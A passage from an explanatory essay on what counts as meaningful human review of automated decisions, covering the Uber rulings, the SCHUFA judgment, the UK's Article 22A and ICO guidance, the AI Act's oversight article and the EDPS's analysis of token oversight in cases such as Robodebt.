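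The claims insurer could do better than Uber in court, because every month it could produce 20 cases in which the reviewer had changed the outcome. But it could do this for A, B and C alike, so the cases would not distinguish between the three reviewers. They might also not be enough in an individual claimant's case, because the Amsterdam judges considered each driver separately, and 20 overrides on other people's claims do not show that anyone thought about his. An interview would be better evidence because it shows that someone gathered information the software lacked. It would not show that the reviewer was free to use that information, since A could telephone a claimant, believe him and still sign the refusal.

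In a more recent Uber case, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to the French regulator's announcement, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch regulator found no human intervention when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, so the fine was not for token review. Uber replied, in a report carried by Euronext, that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Reuters' *Data Protection Authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber will appeal.

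### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, traced a decision to a point even further from the person who signed it. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score for her. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

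The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused a consumer loan if the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

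The Amsterdam judges examined what Uber's reviewers did, whereas the Court of Justice looked at how far the outcome depended on the score. A borrower therefore does not have to find out what a bank clerk was thinking. The same approach might apply to the vendor of a claims system if the insurer follows its recommendations 98% of the time. However, the Court did not say how much reliance counts as strong, and a judge could again mistake a clerk like C for one who copies the score.

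The mistake would matter less here than in Mobley's case. A borrower who benefits from the *SCHUFA* ruling gets an explanation from whoever can give one, and she has good reason to want it even if the clerk was conscientious.

Other borrowers and drivers may get no explanation because a person reviewed their case properly. The Amsterdam court held that the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic covers only solely automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed was not entitled to it. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person ultimately makes, and notes that Austria's regulator granted such a request in 2020. The EU's AI Act, completed after Metikoš wrote, partly addresses this in Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, even if a person made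 the decision.

### The UK's Article 22A

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended it. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

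The rules are stricter for sensitive information, including health information. An organisation can base a solely automated decision on such information only with the person's explicit consent, or if a contract or a law requires the decision and there is also a recognised public interest. An insurer that refuses medical claims could therefore face serious consequences if a regulator decides that its reviewers approve the system's recommendations without properly assessing them.

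The UK's information regulator set out its interpretation in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, which it issued for consultation as a draft on 31 March 2026. ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.) A reviewer should do or have the following every time she decides about a person:

- She assesses the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome.
- She is able to influence the outcome.
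- She has the discretion and authority to change it.
- She has enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks.
- She takes the relevant information into account.

The organisation should keep a record of the reviewer's involvement. Spot checks are not enough, because decisions about some people would go unchecked, and neither is a review after the decision has taken effect. The final stage of the Utah prescription pilot would fail on both grounds, because physicians check a weekly sample of prescriptions the AI has already issued. In the UK, those prescriptions would count as solely automated decisions.

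Designing or configuring a system does not count as meaningful involvement either, because it happens long before a decision about any particular person. This rule is sensible for deciding whether a claimant has had a review, but it leaves out the manager who sets the refusal threshold, who may affect far more claims than any reviewer.

### The ICO's recruitment inquiry

*Meaningful human involvement* describes the ICO's findings from asking employers about automated recruitment tools. Typically, a tool scored each candidate's application or test, and a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through to the next stage. The evidence the ICO saw indicated that most employers were in practice making solely automated decisions, although they believed the tools only supported their managers' decisions.

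In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but he looks first at the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, although the manager clicked on each one and could have opened any candidate's answers.

One manager can therefore give some candidates a real review and others none, on the same day and using the same software. Successful candidates are more likely to have had a review than rejected ones, who needed it more. An auditor who checked only the people an employer had hired would greatly overrate its process. The same could happen at an insurer whose reviewers read large claims carefully but approve refusals of small ones with little scrutiny.

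The employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when they had many applications. A manager who spends three minutes on each of 500 applicants needs 25 hours, and employers buy these tools to save that time. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

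Employers can either make sure that a person really considers every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. The second option may help some candidates. An applicant who knows that her rejection was automated, and can ask a person to review her application, is better off than one whose employer insists that a manager has already reviewed hers.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

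Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as those used to recruit staff or assess creditworthiness. The vendor must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

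The Act serves a different purpose from Article 22 of the GDPR. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), reads Article 14 of the Act as treating human involvement as a protection against the harmful effects of algorithmic decisions. Article 14 is mainly about what an overseer is able to do, so a vendor could satisfy much of it with a well-designed override button even if nobody ever used it. By contrast, the final Dutch guidance on the GDPR requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

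When the EU passed the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 14 would start to apply to most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Deployers should check the current timetable for their kind of system and whether the Act lists it as high-risk. The Act mentions insurance only for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health cover, so a system that recommends refusing claims may not be high-risk.

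### The European Data Protection Supervisor on mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the regulator for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines the mistaken assumptions people make when they put a person in charge of an automated system, rather than interpreting the law. Several of these assumptions also underlie the rulings above.

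An AI system may in effect make a decision even when a person supervises it. Police in Durham, in northern England, used a tool called HART to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers had the final say about each suspect, but they frequently followed the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding and design its oversight on that basis. This is a stricter test than the one in the first Uber ruling, where the involvement of two employees was enough for the court to find that a decision wasn't automated.

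Operators also can't be assumed to have the means and the authority to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the classification, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Advisers in those offices were in much the same position as Reviewer A.

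The third assumption concerns operators' intentions. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a computer compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records, and the government sent debt notices where they differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy. The employees could in theory have overridden the system, so a regulator who asked only about their authority would have missed the problem.

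The EDPS is clearer about penalties than the other bodies. It says that operators can exercise agency only if they do not fear "implicit or explicit consequences" from their organisation when they override a system. A could fear implicit consequences even if A's manager has never mentioned overrides.

Its practical proposals include enough time for each case, regular external audits and a second reviewer for critical decisions. The second reviewer can either check the first one's decision or judge the case without knowing it. Separate judgments would probably have been better for Uber's risk team, but they protect people only if at least one reviewer is willing to disagree with the software.

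The EDPS gives mixed advice on explanations of AI recommendations. It calls the belief that they improve oversight a mistaken assumption, citing an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. It later recommends making systems explainable, while conceding that explanations can increase overreliance.

The EDPS also takes up the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which borrows from democratic theory. Voters rely on elections, courts and term limits rather than assuming that politicians are honest. Laux would apply the same distrust to overseers, for example by rotating them, having several people decide together, publishing tests of their performance and letting the people affected go to court. These measures would catch careless or biased reviewers. They would help A mainly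 if the published tests led someone to ask why she performed so much better when her manager was not watching.

### What counts as proof

The courts and regulators look for different evidence, and an insurer could satisfy one of them and fail another.

| Source | Authority and competence | Information and time | Effect on outcomes | Freedom from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court in *Staub* | Takes the manager's authority for granted | Did her facts come from the biased supervisor? | Was the dismissal justified apart from the biased report? | Not considered |
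| Amsterdam Court of Appeal on Uber | Not enough that staff had the final say | Did anyone hear the driver's side? | Wanted examples of staff influencing decisions | Not considered |
| Court of Justice in *SCHUFA* | Not considered | Not considered | Did the lender draw strongly on the score? | Not considered |
| ICO's draft guidance | Both required | Training and relevant data required, with no minimum time | Must be able to change the outcome before it takes effect | Requires "discretion", without mentioning penalties |
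| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Both required | Must understand the system and its limits | Must be able to override, with no test of whether she does | Not mentioned |
| EDPS | Both required | Both required, including enough time | Oversight should improve decisions, and auditors should check reliance | Required |

Authority is the easiest to prove, because a deployer can write it into a job description. Competence is nearly as easy to prove if a training certificate is enough. A court can learn little from either about the claims reviewers, because they all have the same job description and could all have attended the same course.

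Changed outcomes are better evidence, but a court can misread either a low or a high number of overrides. The EDPS mentions an audit that found Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, 95% of the time. It rightly treats this as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of token review. If judges demanded a minimum number of overrides, deployers could easily meet it by telling reviewers to reverse a few recommendations a month, and some of the people affected would lose payments they were owed.

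Review time gets little attention. In its draft, the ICO says when a review must happen but not how long it should take. No single figure would suit every kind of decision, but a regulator could ask a deployer how long its staff need to read a typical file without the system, and compare that with the time it allows them.

Few of these bodies ask whether an approver can refuse without being punished for it. The ICO already wants a reviewer to have discretion, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that an approver has none if she is punished whenever she uses it to refuse. A claimant making this argument would need different records from the ones Uber failed to produce. Notes of each review would show that the approver had opened the file and considered it, perhaps at length, but the claimant would need her appraisals to show why she signed.
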